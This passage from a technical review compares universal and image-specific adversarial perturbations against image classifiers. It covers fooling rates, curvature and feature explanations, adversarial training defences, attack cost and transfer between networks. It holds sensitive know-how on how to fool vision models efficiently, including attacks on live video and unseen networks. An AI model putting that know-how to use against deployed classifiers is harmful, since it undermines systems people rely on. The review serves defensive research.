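| DeepFool | 12% | 37% | 10% | 29% |
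| 2017 algorithm | 11% | 36% | 9% | 28% |

Kamath and colleagues call these rates comparable to the state of the art, but that is true only for attackers with very few images. With 10,000 images, the 2017 algorithm fooled VGG-16 90% of the time at a relative length of 4%. The shared direction given by the singular vector is easy to find but is a weak attack on its own, and more images didn't help it in the same way. Samples of 128 and 1,024 gave about the same rates as 64.

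Even a sample of 64 images is enough to find better directions. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) looked for the perturbation that most changes the output of a hidden layer, the approach that later reached 52% on VGG-16. According to Kamath and colleagues, it achieved more than 40% with 64 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, while the 2017 algorithm managed 14% on VGG-19 under the same conditions. Finding the best layer and norms took a long search.

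Kamath and colleagues also prove a bound on how much strength the shared direction can lose. Let u(x) be the attack direction for image x, scaled to length 1, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ over all images. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when all the attack directions lie on one line. For any δ between 0 and √λ, they show that

universal fooling rate ≥ image-specific fooling rate − (1 − λ)/(1 − δ²)

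if the universal perturbation is 1/δ times as long as the longest image-specific one. They assume that any perturbation reaching far enough in an image's attack direction will also change its label. With λ = 0.9, δ = 0.5 and an image-specific rate of 95%, a perturbation twice as long would have a fooling rate of at least 82%.

This can't be right for a single fixed perturbation, because the linear classifier with two classes has λ = 1, and the bound would imply no loss at all. The proof allows the perturbation to be +v on some images and −v on others. An attacker who must use one sign for every image can choose the sign that works on more of them, which guarantees only half as much, or 41% in the example. A singular vector gives the line along which images are vulnerable, but not which way to push each one, which may be one reason it does so much worse than a perturbation optimised to change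 labels.

### Boundaries that bend towards the image

Curvature can make the sign matter less. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) models the boundary near each image as a curved surface instead of a flat one. In this model, the curvature is positive in a given direction if the surface bends towards the image in that direction.

Suppose the boundary is at a distance r from an image, and the attacker moves the image a distance t sideways, at right angles to the shortest path. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary bends towards the image with curvature κ, the remaining distance is about

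r − κt²/2

and the image crosses when t = √(2r/κ). The formula contains t², so moving the image either way along the same line has the same effect. A shared perturbation can then fool the network on two images that would need opposite signs if their boundaries were flat.

The surface needs to bend only slightly. For a typical ImageNet image, r is about 50, and the universal perturbation has a length of 2,000. Setting t = 2,000 gives κ = 0.000025, the curvature of a sphere with a radius of 40,000. Such a surface is practically flat over a distance of 50, so the bend that makes the universal attack possible would barely affect an image-specific attack.

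Curvature helps a universal attacker only if it occurs in the same directions for many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* proves that small universal perturbations exist if the decision boundaries near most images curve positively along most directions of some common subspace. The more the boundaries curve, the smaller the perturbation can be. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report that the positively curved directions of trained networks are largely the same from image to image. According to *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a 2020 review, most of the squared length of universal perturbations lies in the subspace of these shared directions.

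This is good evidence that universal perturbations and shared curvature occur together, but weaker evidence that curvature is the cause. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* also notes that a curved boundary isn't necessarily easier to attack than a flat one, because the difficulty depends on the boundary's distance from the image. It also reports that a network's boundaries share their orientation across images as well as their curved directions, so an attack might exploit either or both.

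### How much a new network can learn from each kind

The geometric studies leave open what the shared directions look like to a network. Park and colleagues approached this by asking how much information about the classes each kind of perturbation contains. They used a test that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues had devised in 2019 for image-specific perturbations:

1. Take an ordinary training image and choose a target class at random.
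2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network assign the image to that class.
3. Relabel the image with the target class. A picture of a dog may now carry the label "truck".
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The visible content of the training images is unrelated to their new labels, so the new network can learn about trucks only from the perturbations. If it then recognises ordinary trucks, the perturbations must contain patterns that real trucks also have. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features if they help predict the class but a small perturbation can reverse them.

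Park and colleagues ran the test with the same network, classes and ℓ2 budget as in their experiment with cut-out squares. Image-specific perturbations taught the new network enough to label 74.5% of ordinary images correctly. Universal ones taught it enough for only 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. The gap was similar in two other settings:

| Dataset and budget | Image-specific | Universal |
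|---|---|---|
| Ten ImageNet groups, ℓ2 of about 1,530 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten ImageNet groups, ℓ∞ of 8 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of about 255 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

A universal perturbation fails on some images, and including those would have misled the new network during training. Park and colleagues therefore kept only the images on which the perturbation succeeded, and cut the image-specific training set to match.

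They also varied the number of images that share a perturbation, which follows the chain from single images to large groups:

| Images sharing a perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

The accuracies for two, four and eight images are too close to rank. But the overall decline is steep, and most of it has happened by 32 images.

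Sharing a perturbation between images changes which patterns it contains, and a smaller budget doesn't have the same effect. When Park and colleagues halved the budget of the image-specific perturbations, the new network's accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than at the full budget and far above the 57.1% when pairs of images shared a perturbation. Choosing similar images to share a perturbation barely helped. When they all came from one of the 60 original ImageNet classes, the accuracy was only 27.1%.

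An image-specific attacker can probably draw on many faint cues, including some that work only in combination with that particular image, while a universal attacker can use only the few that work on almost every image. That would explain part of why universal attacks are weaker. However, the test measures what a new network can learn, not how well the perturbations attack the old one, so its link to the gap in success rates is indirect.

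The cues that remain are less fragile. Park and colleagues shifted perturbations sideways or vertically before adding them to the images. The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to 10%, the level of chance, after a shift of more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept some of their effect at much larger shifts. This makes sense because shifting the perturbation one way is much like shifting the picture the other way, and a perturbation that works on every picture should also work on shifted pictures.

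Park and colleagues found that repeated runs for one target class produced perturbations with the same patterns in different places. Such perturbations can be almost at right angles when compared pixel by pixel and still contain the same features. This casts doubt on the conclusion of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who took the nearly right angles between five universal perturbations for GoogLeNet as a sign of diversity.

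### Whether the picture or the perturbation decides the output

Zhang, Benz and colleagues introduced DF-UAP in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020). In the same paper, they ran the attacked network, a VGG-19, on the image alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They calculated how closely the logits for the sum correlate with those for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

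To check that this correlation measures influence, they added together the two photographs in each of 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs. In 96% of those cases, the matching photograph had the higher correlation.

When random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale was added to a picture, the logits for the sum had a correlation of 0.91 with those for the picture alone. When a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion" was added instead, the logits for the sum followed those for the perturbation, and their correlation with the picture's logits was close to zero. An untargeted universal perturbation also affected the logits more than the picture did, but by a smaller margin.

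An image-specific perturbation from PGD had almost no influence by this measure. The logits for the picture plus the perturbation still resembled those for the picture alone, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise, yet the label changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation contains features of its own, with the picture acting as noise, while an image-specific perturbation forms features only together with its picture. They acknowledge that the method assumes two independent inputs, and an image-specific perturbation depends on its picture. The main comparison uses a single randomly chosen picture, with others in the supplement.

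If images act only as noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 from ImageNet and from three unrelated photograph collections, then measured how often each perturbation moved ImageNet test images into the target class. They averaged the results over eight target classes.

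| Pictures used | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| COCO (everyday objects) | 75.1% | 65.7% |
| Pascal VOC (objects) | 74.7% | 65.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 73.4% | 62.5% |

The choice of photographs made little difference, as predicted. But plain white images and random noise gave worse results, so calling the photographs "noise" is an exaggeration. The perturbation still has to overcome the kind of content found in photographs.

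This may explain why a universal perturbation needs a larger budget. It has to supply enough evidence for the wrong class to outweigh whatever the picture shows, whereas an image-specific perturbation can change how the network responds to what is already there. The street-scene comparison by Mummadi and colleagues supports this, since only the image-specific perturbation could weaken the picture's own edges.

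Zhang and colleagues find that universal perturbations contain dominant features, and Park and colleagues find that they contain little useful information about the classes. These results are compatible, because a crude pattern can dominate the predictions of the network it was designed for and still be of little use for training a new network to recognise real sea lions.

### Where geometry and features disagree

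The geometric and feature accounts largely describe the same thing in different terms. If a network uses a pattern as evidence for "sea lion" in almost any picture, adding that pattern moves almost any picture towards the boundary with that class. In geometric terms, the pattern is a shared direction. Jetley, Lord and Torr, whose analysis is geometric, argue that the directions in which a network is vulnerable are largely the ones it relies on for correct predictions. Zhang and colleagues agree with them that universal perturbations act like features of a class.

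Jetley, Lord and Torr argue that universal perturbations act like features by exploiting the directions in which the decision boundary is strongly curved, while Zhang and colleagues say that strong features are enough to explain the effect, whatever the boundary's shape. Reversing a perturbation v would help to distinguish between these explanations. If curvature is the main cause, −v should change about as many labels as v. If v works because it contains the features of a sea lion, −v should make "sea lion" less likely, and any labels −v changes would need another explanation.

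## The gap on networks trained to resist attacks

The results of PGD and the best universal attack differ by at most 10 points on a standard CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8. On networks trained to resist attacks, the gap is 40 to 89 points.

### Training against one kind of attack or the other

Adversarial training adds perturbations to the training images and keeps the correct labels. Mądry and colleagues compute a new PGD perturbation for every image and look for network weights that minimise the adversarial risk, ρ_adv in the earlier notation. Shafahi and colleagues' universal adversarial training instead minimises the universal risk ρ_uni, in which all images share one perturbation v.

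The method keeps a single universal perturbation, v, throughout training, because computing a new one after every change to the weights would take far too long. For each batch of 128 images, it updates the weights using the images with the current v added, then updates v once to raise the loss. Training with seven-step PGD takes about four times as much computation as this method.

They then attacked each trained network with universal perturbations, FGSM and 20-step PGD. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. The last column is accuracy under the universal attack minus accuracy under PGD.

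| Trained against | Clean | Universal | FGSM | PGD | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | 95.2% | 9.2% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 9.2 |
| FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% | 51.0 |
| FGSM after a random step | – | 57.0% | 97.5% | 0.0% | 57.0 |
| PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 40.3 |
| Universal, Adam update | 94.3% | 91.6% | – | 2.6% | 89.0 |
| Universal, sign update | 93.5% | 91.8% | 37.3% | 17.2% | 74.6 |

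Mądry and colleagues report the same 45.8% for the PGD-trained network under 20-step PGD. Their figures for the standard network under FGSM and PGD are higher than those in the table, possibly because the two groups attacked different copies of the network.

A universal attack lowers the PGD-trained network's accuracy by about one percentage point, while PGD lowers it by 41. The two networks trained against universal attacks lose two or three points to a universal attack, but PGD still makes them misclassify most images.

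The "sign" and "Adam" rows differ only in how v changes during training. The sign rule moves every pixel value by the full budget of 8 after each batch, so a value of +8 can drop to 0 after one batch and reach −8 after the next. The network therefore trains on a perturbation that keeps changing, which probably explains why it resists PGD somewhat better. Shafahi and colleagues say that v is more accurately described as universal to a mini-batch.

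FGSM results are again misleading for the FGSM-trained networks. The first network is more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, yet PGD fools it on every image. A comparison using only FGSM would make the universal attack look 44 points stronger than the image-specific one. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them.

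Twenty steps of PGD may also be weaker than the best possible attack on a defended network. AutoAttack, which combines several image-specific attacks, is widely considered the most reliable test of a defence, according to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026). A stronger attack could lower the 45.8% and the 17.2%, which would widen both gaps.

### Why resistance carries over in only one direction

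The risk inequality implies that a network with 45% accuracy under the best possible image-specific attack has at least 45% accuracy under every universal attack with the same norm and budget. The PGD-trained network stays far above 45% under universal attacks, because most images that PGD can make it misclassify require a perturbation tailored to the image.

A network that resists universal attacks doesn't necessarily resist image-specific ones. Suppose each of 100 images has exactly one perturbation within the budget that fools the network, and no two images have the same one. A universal attacker can fool the network on only one image, leaving 99% accuracy, while an image-specific attacker can fool it on all 100. The network trained with the Adam update comes close to this extreme, with 91.6% accuracy under universal attack and 2.6% under image-specific attack.

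A defender can weaken universal attacks by moving the decision boundaries further from the images or by making the vulnerable directions of different images less alike. Only the first also protects against image-specific attacks. In the simple model where the vulnerable directions of any two images have a cosine similarity of ρ, a perturbation shared by very many images has √ρ times the effect of an image-specific perturbation of the same length. Reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would therefore require a universal perturbation ten times as long, without making image-specific attacks any harder.

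Mummadi and colleagues found a sign that training does make images less alike in this sense. Their undefended ImageNet network gave the same wrong label to nearly all universally perturbed images, while their defended networks' mistakes were spread over many labels.

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* introduced CITRUS, a method for training networks to provably resist universal attacks. For each image in a batch, CITRUS computes an image-specific perturbation, then trains the network to withstand that perturbation, and small variations on it, on all the other images. It deliberately leaves image-specific weaknesses alone by never training the network to withstand an image's own perturbation on that image. Adding this training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 lowered clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and barely changed the accuracy guaranteed under universal attacks,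 which went from 39.9% to 40.1%. The inventors warn that their kind of training could give a false sense of security where image-specific attacks are feasible.

The same paper could guarantee only 0.9% accuracy for universal adversarial training and 0.0% for PGD training. The 91.8% and 86.1% in the table therefore show accuracy only against the attacks that researchers have tried. The low guarantees don't prove that successful universal attacks exist on all the other images, since a proof method can fail on an image that no attack can fool.

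### The smallest universal budget after training

Mummadi and colleagues measured the robustness of defended networks by the smallest attack budget that makes them misclassify 75% of images. Their method, shared adversarial training, divides each training batch into groups and computes one PGD perturbation per group. With groups of 64 and batches of 128, each batch needs two perturbations. Groups of one give ordinary image-specific adversarial training, which takes about as long as shared training. The defender can choose the training budget and how heavily to weight attacked images against clean ones, so each method produces a range of networks, some of which are in the table.

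| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Smallest universal ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Standard | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| | Shared, groups of 64 | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| | Shared, groups of 64 | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| | Image-specific | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| | Image-specific | 83.0% | 50.6 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, wide ResNet-50 | Standard | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| | Shared, groups of 32 | 77.4% | 14.9 |
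| | Shared, groups of 32 | 72.7% | 25.6 |
| | Image-specific | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Shared training triples the budget a universal attacker needs on both datasets and lowers clean accuracy by three to five points. At similar clean accuracy, the attacker needs a larger budget than with image-specific training, by about 6 units on CIFAR-10 and under 2 on the ImageNet subset. The ImageNet difference is too small to be strong evidence, because the results on that dataset don't rise steadily with the training budget and sometimes drop by several units.

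Mummadi and colleagues didn't measure the smallest image-specific budget on either dataset, but other results allow a rough estimate for CIFAR-10. The smaller of the two PGD-trained networks that Mądry and colleagues tested misclassified only 56% of images under PGD at a budget of 8, so reaching 75% would take more than 8. The universal budget for a network with similar training was 50.6, which is at most about 6 times the image-specific budget. On standard networks, the universal attacker needed about 19 to 30 times the image-specific budget. The networks and training settings differ, but the change is large enough to suggest that training against image-specific attacks raises the image-specific attacker's budget by a larger factor than the universal attacker's.

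One reason is that universal perturbations can only get so large before they hide the picture. Some of those made for the most resistant CIFAR-10 networks hid it completely, so a person couldn't have classified it either.

### Both budgets on street scenes

Mummadi and colleagues measured the budgets for both universal and image-specific attacks on Cityscapes, where the attacker tries to make a segmentation network output one particular false street scene. An attack succeeds when 95% of pixels get the false scene's labels. All the figures are upper bounds, and the image-specific figure for the standard network is inferred from their statement that training to resist attacks raised it fourfold.

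| Training | Smallest image-specific ε | Smallest universal ε | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | about 2.8 | 19.9 | 7 |
| Image-specific | 11 | 62.5 | 6 |
| Shared, groups of 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 | 19 |

Image-specific training raises both budgets and leaves the ratio between them about the same. Shared training raises the universal budget further but reduces the image-specific one by almost half. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations can only add patterns to a scene, and that shared training trains the network to ignore such patterns but not to cope with perturbations that erase what is already there.

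The training budgets may also have contributed. The researchers matched the two defended networks on clean performance, which allowed a budget of 30 for shared training but only 8 for image-specific training. The comparison shows what a defender gets for the same loss of clean performance, which is the practical question, but it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing.

### One perturbation per class

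Class-wise perturbations, each computed for all images of one class, fall between image-specific and universal ones. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* that universal perturbations don't affect all classes equally. On a standard ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 lowered accuracy for every class except "bird", probably because it pushed images towards "bird", which was already the correct label for the bird images. Separate perturbations for each class lowered accuracy to around 10% or less in all ten.

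They then used one perturbation per class in universal adversarial training, updating the perturbations and the weights together. The next table shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under an ordinary universal attack, again at a budget of 8.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | CIFAR-100, wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% → 20.9% | 96.2% → 20.2% | 81.9% → 5.4% |
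| PGD | 83.8% → 82.6% | 86.8% → 86.1% | 60.5% → 59.8% |
| Universal | 93.7% → 88.5% | 94.4% → 89.8% | 76.0% → 71.8% |
| Class-wise | 93.6% → 93.0% | 94.9% → 94.8% | 77.1% → 74.0% |

PGD training has the lowest accuracy under universal attack of the three defences, and Benz and colleagues call it the least robust. But nearly all of that deficit is already there on clean images. The attack lowers the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by only 0.7 to 1.2 points, compared with 4 to 5 for networks given universal training. These results also support the 86.1% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for their PGD-trained network, since Benz and colleagues used a different universal attack, the one from DF-UAP.

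Class-wise training should protect better against image-specific attacks than universal training does, because it trains the network against a stronger attacker. But the researchers didn't test these networks against image-specific attacks, so the gap on them is unknown.

### Recent defences

Newer work on defences has the same omission. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity in a network's deep layers in a few neurons. To counter this, the method alters clean images to produce the same concentration and fine-tunes an existing network to label them correctly.

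On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 10, this raised accuracy under a targeted universal attack from 13.4% to 61.7% and lowered clean accuracy by two percentage points. That test reused perturbations computed for the original network. With new perturbations computed for the repaired network, accuracy was 48.0%, which is the fairer figure. The inventors tested the repaired networks only against universal attacks and left other kinds to future work, while *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* lists only image-specific attacks in its evaluation.

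One comparison in *Democratic Training* seems to contradict the results for PGD-trained networks. After fine-tuning with untargeted PGD, six networks averaged only 29.5% accuracy under universal attack. However, this fine-tuning used clean images amounting to at most 5% of the training data, and it probably produced little resistance to PGD itself. A network gains protection from universal attacks by resisting image-specific ones, and training against image-specific attacks doesn't guarantee that resistance. TRADES, an established form of image-specific adversarial training, left accuracy under universal attack at 81.6% in the same comparison, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

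### Why the gap on standard networks looks small

The gap can't be larger than the network's accuracy under the universal attack. A standard ImageNet ResNet-101 was 7.2% accurate under the universal attack by Shafahi and colleagues, so the gap was at most 7.2 points. After universal adversarial training with a budget of 10, the same architecture was 74.4% accurate. Shafahi and colleagues give no PGD result for the trained network, but they wrote that no ImageNet network could resist image-specific attacks with a budget that large. If PGD reduced its accuracy to almost zero, the gap would be about 74 points.

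The gap is therefore small on standard networks because standard training leaves them so vulnerable that a budget of 8 or 10 is more than enough for both kinds of attack. The small gap there isn't evidence that universal attacks are generally almost as strong as image-specific ones.

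## What the universal attacker gains: computation, data and transfer

A universal attack is weaker, but the attacker does all the computing before the target images arrive. The perturbation may also keep more of its strength than an image-specific one on a network the attacker has never seen.

### When the universal attack becomes cheaper

Nearly all the cost of either kind of attack comes from computing image gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A universal attacker who makes P passes over N sample images computes P × N gradients. An image-specific attacker who takes T steps on each of n pictures computes T × n. The two costs are equal when

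n = P × N / T

On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues computed 50,000 gradients in ten passes over 5,000 images. The same number of gradients would be enough to run 20-step PGD on 2,500 images, ten-step MI-FGSM on 5,000 or FGSM on 50,000. For each new image, the image-specific attacker has to compute another T gradients, while the universal attacker only adds v. Running 20-step PGD on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take a million gradients, 20 times as many as the universal attack.

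The break-even point varies a lot between universal attacks. The last row of the table is a rough estimate for DM-UAP, a 2025 method that takes ten steps adjusting the network and ten adjusting the images before every update of v.

| Universal attack | Image gradients | Pictures at break-even with 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20,480 | 1,024 |
| Shafahi and colleagues, ImageNet | 50,000 | 2,500 |
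| Weng and colleagues, ImageNet | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| DM-UAP, ImageNet | about 4.2 million | about 210,000 |

DM-UAP fooled five networks 1 to 7 percentage points more often than the plain averaged-loss attack did. An attacker with only a few thousand pictures to alter would do better to spend the computation on PGD.

However, attacks that take equal computation don't necessarily do equal damage. On a standard network, 20-step PGD leaves almost no correct answers at the perturbation sizes usually allowed for universal attacks, and an attacker who needs less damage could take fewer steps. With five steps, the break-even point for the ImageNet attack rises from 2,500 pictures to 10,000. One step may be too few, since the one-step attack FGSM did less damage than a good universal perturbation on the wide residual network for CIFAR-10. On that network, the universal attack is stronger and, beyond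 about 20,000 pictures, also takes less computation.

### Measured times

Shafahi and colleagues also timed their attack and the 2017 algorithm in their ImageNet comparison, where both made ten passes over the same images.

| Network | Averaged loss | 2017 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-V1 | 482 seconds | 9,856 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 953 seconds | 6,076 seconds |

The averaged-loss attack was about 20 times as fast as the 2017 algorithm on Inception-V1 and 6 times as fast on VGG-16. The 2017 algorithm is slow because it runs DeepFool on one image at a time, and each DeepFool step needs gradients for several classes. The averaged-loss attack needs one gradient per image, which a graphics processor can compute in batches.

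These times give a rough break-even point for the 2017 algorithm. If PGD computed gradients at the same speed as the averaged-loss attack, the algorithm's 9,856 seconds would cover 20-step PGD on about 51,000 pictures, slightly more than the whole ImageNet validation set. On VGG-16, the break-even point is about 16,000 pictures. The saving in computation was therefore much smaller in 2017 than after researchers stopped using DeepFool.

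Computing the perturbation in advance can matter more than reducing the total computation. At the speed measured on Inception-V1, 20-step PGD could process about five pictures a second, too few for ordinary video at 25 or 30 frames a second. It would probably be slower on a live feed, because the attacker can't batch frames that arrive one by one. Adding a stored perturbation takes almost no time. Shafahi and colleagues mention attackers who can't compute a perturbation on the spot, and those who won't choose which object to disguise until they are in the field.

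According to Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, an attack that can only send pictures to the target and read the labels often needs 5,000 to 50,000 queries per picture to produce a particular wrong label. A universal perturbation computed on another network needs no queries. It can also serve as the starting point for a query-based attack, and Xu and colleagues report that combining the two cut the number of queries by nearly 80%.

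### How many sample images the attacker needs

Unlike an image-specific attacker, who needs only the picture under attack, a universal attacker needs a set of sample images. The 2017 algorithm can work with a modest number. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations for GoogLeNet from samples of different sizes. The smallest sample had 500 images, one for every two ImageNet classes, and the resulting perturbation still fooled the network on more than 30% of the validation images. With 10,000 images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the fooling rate was 78.9%.

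Perturbations computed from 10,000 images show little sign of overfitting to them. Across six networks and both norms, the fooling rate on those images was at most 2.4 percentage points higher than on the validation images.

Shafahi and colleagues repeated the experiment on Inception-V3, again with a budget of 10. Their attack became much stronger once the sample contained more than 1,000 images, the number of classes in ImageNet. Extra computation can't explain the improvement, because the attack used 50,000 gradients for 500 images (100 passes) and only 40,000 for 4,000 images (ten passes). With few images, v can fit details that those images happen to share, and extra passes don't correct this.

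Weng and colleagues found that sample size mattered much less. On ResNet-50, also with a budget of 10, their perturbations had high fooling rates with 100 images, and larger samples made little difference, both for untargeted attacks and for attacks aimed at the class "grey owl". This is hard to reconcile with the result on Inception-V3, since both groups used cross-entropy losses. The networks, update rules and measures differ, but neither experiment isolates the effect of any of these differences. A few thousand images were enough in both cases.

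*Fast-UAP* (Dai and Shu, 2019) also reduces the number of images needed, by choosing pushes that point the same way, so that they reinforce one another instead of partly cancelling. On seven ImageNet networks with a budget of 10, it reached the chosen fooling rates in less time and with fewer images than the 2017 algorithm it modifies. The 2017 algorithm never reached 80% on VGG-16, VGG-19 or ResNeXt-101, however many of the 10,000 available images it used.

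Targeted perturbations computed from other photograph collections worked about as well as those from ImageNet. Weng and colleagues found a similar result for untargeted perturbations, using 20,000 images from either ImageNet or COCO. With the cosine loss, the fooling rate on ResNet-50 was 94.8% with ImageNet and 93.3% with COCO, and on the two VGG networks the difference was under half a percentage point. But with a margin loss, which pushes the score of the original class below that of another class, switching from ImageNet to COCO lowered the rate on ResNet-50 from 87.3% to 72.9%.

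### Universal perturbations on unfamiliar networks

So far the attacker has had the target's weights. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested each perturbation on five networks other than the one they computed it for. The table gives fooling rates on the ImageNet validation images at an ℓ∞ budget of 10, with source networks in rows and targets in columns.

| Source | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
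|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 57.2% | 64.0% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 93.3% | 74.0% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 71.8% | 93.7% |

On average, a universal perturbation fools its source network on 84% of images and other networks on 52%. The perturbation from VGG-19 fools the other five networks on 54% to 74% of images, but the highest rate is for VGG-16, which has almost the same design. A perturbation's strength on its source doesn't predict how well it transfers. The perturbation from ResNet-152 is stronger on its source than the one from VGG-19, yet it transfers less well to every network that both were tested on.

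### Image-specific perturbations on unfamiliar networks

Strong image-specific attacks can lose far more of their success when transferred to other networks. Dong and colleagues also tested their ImageNet perturbations, which had an ℓ∞ budget of 16, on networks other than the source. The figures below are average success rates on the other three standard networks.

| Source | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | MI-FGSM |
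|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 26.6% | 19.6% | 44.1% |
| Inception v4 | 28.8% | 26.6% | 55.6% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 28.8% | 27.1% | 60.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 30.2% | 23.5% | 49.1% |

Iterated FGSM succeeded on at least 98.6% of images when the attacker had the target network's weights, but on only about a quarter when the target was a different network. It transferred slightly less well than single-step FGSM from every source network. Taking more steps made it transfer worse, although more steps strengthen the attack on the source network. Adding momentum roughly doubled the success rate on other networks.

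Dong and colleagues attribute this poor transfer to overfitting, which may affect universal perturbations less. A universal perturbation has to work on thousands of images, so it can't depend on a peculiarity of the source network near any one of them. It may still depend on peculiarities that the source network shows on all images, which would explain why it too is weaker on other networks.

Both tables include ResNet-152 as a source, though in different versions. Its universal perturbation had an average fooling rate of 47% on other networks, with a budget of 10. The image-specific attacks had a budget of 16, and their success rates were 49% for MI-FGSM and 24% for iterated FGSM. In a separate test with perturbations made on Inception v3, the success rate on another network grew roughly in proportion to the budget. If that also holds for perturbations made on ResNet-152, MI-FGSM would succeed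 on about 31% of images at a budget of 10.

The universal attack's figure is clearly higher, but it is a fooling rate, while MI-FGSM's is a success rate. On a target with 70% accuracy, a fooling rate of 47% could correspond to a success rate anywhere between 24% and 67%. The universal attack's success rate may therefore be much higher than MI-FGSM's or somewhat lower.

Image-specific attackers can also compute each perturbation on several networks at once. When Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks, MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 was 87.9%, compared with 54% to 70% using any one of the three. A universal attacker could also average over networks, so this advantage isn't unique to image-specific attacks.

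### Both kinds from the same source

Weng and colleagues made a closer comparison between fixed universal perturbations, which they computed directly, and generators trained to make a different perturbation for each image. They used the same source networks, the same 20,000 ImageNet images and an ℓ∞ budget of 10 for both, and measured the fooling rate. The table uses the loss that transferred best on average for each kind, which was cosine loss for the fixed perturbations and cross-entropy for the generators.

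| Target | From ResNet-50, fixed | From ResNet-50, per picture | From VGG-19, fixed | From VGG-19, per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | 94.8% | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 69.7% | 83.8% | 50.2% | 49.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 57.5% | 58.8% | 52.5% | 42.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.1% | 81.9% | 61.1% | 54.6% |
| VGG-16 | 80.9% | 86.0% | 92.5% | 97.1% |
| Average of the four others | 71.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 60.8% |

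The image-specific attack leads the universal one by about three points on the source network, whether that is ResNet-50 or VGG-19. On other networks, its lead grows to six points when the source is ResNet-50, but it trails by three points when the source is VGG-19. It trails by six points in the VGG-19 case if VGG-16, which is nearly the same network, is left out.

Much of the fixed perturbation's advantage in transfer comes from the cosine loss. With each of the other five losses, the per-picture attack transferred better from both sources. When both attacks used cross-entropy, the per-picture attack led by 18 points from ResNet-50 and 8 from VGG-19. The choice of loss can matter more than whether pictures share a perturbation, since the fixed perturbation's average from ResNet-50 ranged from 35% to 71% across losses.

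A generator, however, is an unusual image-specific attack because it trains on thousands of images, as a universal attack does, and then adapts its output to each image. Its perturbations may transfer well for the same reason that universal ones do. PGD and FGSM don't use other images to compute a perturbation. In the CIFAR-100 tests from *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, a universal attack transferred better than both FGSM and a momentum attack to all four targets.

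The white-box ranking therefore doesn't hold for unknown networks. Universal perturbations probably transfer better than those from plain iterative attacks such as PGD, even though PGD is far stronger when the attacker has the weights. Image-specific attacks designed or trained to transfer can match or beat universal ones, depending on the source network and the loss. A more decisive test would compare a good universal attack with a modern iterative transfer attack, using the same source networks and giving both attacks the same budget at each of several levels.

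### The choice of source and defended targets

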